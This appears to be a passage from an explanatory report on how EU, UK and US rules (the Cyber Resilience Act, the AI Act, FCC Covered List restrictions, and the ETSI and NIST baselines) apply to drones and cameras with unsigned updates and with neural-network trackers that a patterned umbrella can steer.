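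Products sold before the 2027 deadline are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The deadline applies to each unit, so a camera designed in 2025 must comply if its maker first puts that unit on the market in 2028.

One duty already covers older products too. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

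- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or for an incident, within a month of the fuller notification

Smart locks, baby monitors and alarm systems face a stricter assessment than most products. Their makers can avoid some of the cost of outside certification by following approved standards, but those standards are late. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* reports that the standards body ETSI finished 17 drafts in August 2026, but consultation on some of them ran into November, past the EU's target of 30 October.

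The reporting system may also change. In October 2026, EU governments backed national entry points, instead of a single European one, for reports under several laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). That is a negotiating position and not yet law.

### Other rules in the EU and the UK

Since August 2025, EU radio-equipment rules have required internet-connected wireless devices to avoid harming networks. Many must also protect personal data, and devices that handle payments must guard against fraud. Drones are exempt from these two duties because aviation law covers them. EN 18031, a standard that supports the rules, calls for devices to check that updates are genuine and unaltered. The EU intends the Cyber Resilience Act to replace these rules.

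The EU's AI Act addresses attacks on neural networks most directly, requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. A doorbell that only detects people probably isn't high-risk, and the act leaves most requirements for drones to aviation law.

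The UK's product security regime has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. It bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. It doesn't set a minimum length for that period or require updates to be signed.

### American restrictions on drones and cameras

Almost every device that emits radio waves needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors among these components, along with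 their software.

New foreign models therefore can't normally receive authorization. Models that were already authorized can stay on sale, but a new variant needs a new authorization, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones* describes exemptions for toy drones of up to 150 grams without Wi-Fi and, until January 2028, for drones that are on a Pentagon-approved list or meet a "Buy American" standard. Manufacturers can also apply for conditional approval if they plan to move production to the United States.

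Two other FCC measures affect cameras. In July 2026, the FCC stopped imports and sales of certain older equipment from companies already on the list, which include the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since 13 October, it has refused to authorize some products that contain processors or similar parts from listed companies. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC used this rule to block a dashboard camera and a video transmitter containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

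The FCC has proposed two further restrictions. One would stop imports and sales of authorized drones from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG. The other (FCC, 2026) would do the same for foreign drones the agency classes as "military-grade", which include any with thermal cameras or lidar. Owners could keep flying drones they already have. Mondaq's October 2026 review still described both as proposals.

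### Voluntary standards and labels

ETSI's baseline for consumer devices, EN 303 645, requires a device to check updates that arrive over a network. It also calls for manufacturers to disable exposed debug ports and recommends secure boot. These provisions help protect the neural network because it is part of the device's software. The baseline also requires devices to validate input, but only from user interfaces, other programs and networks, and it doesn't mention camera images.

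ETSI's baseline for AI systems, EN 304 223, covers that gap. It requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to publish fingerprints of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them. It also calls for developers to plan for security risks they can't fix with an update. Both baselines are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a similar device baseline, under which only authorised parties should be able to update a device's software. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning sets no requirements for products, but it describes altered inputs, poisoned data and the limits of existing defences.

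NIST's device criteria are also the basis for the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the FCC approved in 2024. The programme's lead administrator withdrew in December 2025. Buyers could learn from the label how long a camera will receive updates, but the criteria don't cover whether printed patterns can cause errors in its neural network.

### Two weaknesses, rule by rule

The table shows how each rule applies to a hypothetical drone with two security problems. The drone accepts updates without checking a signature, so an attacker can replace its neural network. Its tracker also has the weakness that the patterned umbrella exploited in the FlyTrap experiments.

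| Rule | Binding? | Unsigned updates | Tracker that a pattern can steer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Covered | Probably covered, but the remedy is unclear |
| EU radio-equipment rules | Yes | Covered by the supporting standard | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | Covered in general terms | Covered, but the duty probably doesn't apply directly to this drone |
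| UK product security regime | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| FCC Covered List | Yes | Not covered; depends on origin | Not covered; depends on origin |
| ETSI consumer baseline | No | Covered | Not covered |
| ETSI AI baseline | No | Partly covered | Covered |
| NIST device baseline | No | Covered | Not covered |

Unsigned updates are easy to regulate because the remedy is well known and an inspector can test for it by changing one byte of an update and seeing whether the drone installs it. From December 2027, a manufacturer selling a new drone in the EU would find it very hard to justify a design that installs the altered update.

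### When no patch removes the weakness

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require a programming error, so it seems to cover a tracker that someone can steer with an umbrella. One of the act's recitals also lists adversarial attacks among the risks that makers of high-risk AI products should consider.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to the neural networks that drones use to follow people. Researchers have published the umbrella attack, so manufacturers know about it, and nobody has shown how to make these trackers immune. A strict reading of the ban could keep many of these drones off the market. But if regulators accept the weakness as a normal limit of neural networks, manufacturers may do nothing about it. A reasonable compromise is to judge the whole drone, and to allow tracking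 mistakes if the manufacturer shows that a separate distance measurement stops the drone from coming too close.

The reporting rules have a similar problem. The FlyTrap tests don't trigger the 24-hour deadline, because the act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness. If a thief used an umbrella to catch a drone, the owner might know only that it had disappeared. If the manufacturer did learn of the attack, the 14-day deadline for a final report would start only when a corrective or mitigating measure became available. For a weakness with no fix, that might never happen. Turning off the follow feature would count as mitigation, but customers would lose a feature they paid for.

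A software update can't add a missing distance sensor either, and in the United States the FCC's Covered List makes it harder to change the hardware. According to Legal 500, foreign models authorized before the ban must stay identical to the approved version unless the FCC grants a waiver, so a foreign manufacturer would need one to add a distance sensor to an existing drone.

### Does it matter where a drone comes from?

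The best argument for restricting foreign drones is that signed updates don't protect users from whoever holds the signing key. If a manufacturer signs a harmful update, the drone will install it. According to the security assessment behind the FCC's decision, some governments can force companies to hand over flight data or change a drone's behaviour remotely. The assessment also warns that a hostile state could disable fleets that American emergency services use. Testing offers only limited reassurance because it can miss a backdoor, and a drone without one can still receive a harmful update later.

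The ban doesn't affect drones people already own, and earlier models can stay on sale. It also doesn't prevent an American drone from having unsigned updates or a tracker that follows printed patterns. It covers drones from every foreign country, including American allies, although Morrison Foerster says it is widely understood to target China.

FCC rules bar changes, including security patches, to authorized equipment once it is on the Covered List. This could have made existing drones less secure by preventing manufacturers from sending fixes to American customers. The FCC waived the rule for drones in January 2026, a month after listing them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver until at least January 2029.

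The proposal on "military-grade" drones could also discourage the use of lidar, a useful defence that can help a drone detect that a striped wall or a patterned umbrella is closer than it appears on camera. According to Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026), the proposal would affect DJI's Air 3S, Mini 5 Pro and Avata 360 because they use lidar to avoid obstacles. The FCC is concerned that lidar also helps drones map terrain and navigate without GPS. A rule that distinguished short-range obstacle sensors from mapping equipment could address that concern with less harm to safety.

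The FCC tentatively expects little economic harm, partly because it thinks recreational pilots are unlikely to fly military-grade drones. The three DJI models weaken that argument because they are consumer products. DJI called the proposal a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. Mondaq expects the proposal to affect farming, inspection and public-safety drones too. The FCC has asked buyers and manufacturers for evidence of the cost.

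Tariffs add to that cost. Since September 2026, the extra duty has been 25% on most imported drones under 25 kilograms and 100% on heavier drones and those with thermal cameras. Manufacturers must also trace the origin of their chips without a complete list of the companies to avoid. For example, Huawei's own 2023 list of subsidiaries left out HiSilicon, according to Legal 500.

To receive conditional approval, companies making drones, routers and other listed products need a plan for American production as well as a security review. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* describes this as an "industrial-policy bargain". By November 2026, 71 companies had received conditional approval, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). Supporters can point to new American factories, and the FCC says the companies have promised $4.4 billion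 in investment and 4,700 jobs. Because approval depends partly on production plans, the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much safer the products are.

In August 2026, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on a separate Pentagon list (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the Pentagon's conclusions. DJI and its rival Autel have also asked the FCC to reconsider its ban, but the Pentagon opposes their request (Cole, 2026, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*).

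The EU has moved towards judging individual suppliers. Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the EU dropped a plan to let officials designate a whole country as a cybersecurity threat. The Cyber Resilience Act still lets member states restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons, such as foreign government influence. A case-by-case review can examine who controls a drone's updates and where its data go, but it takes longer than a ban and depends on information the supplier may not want to share.
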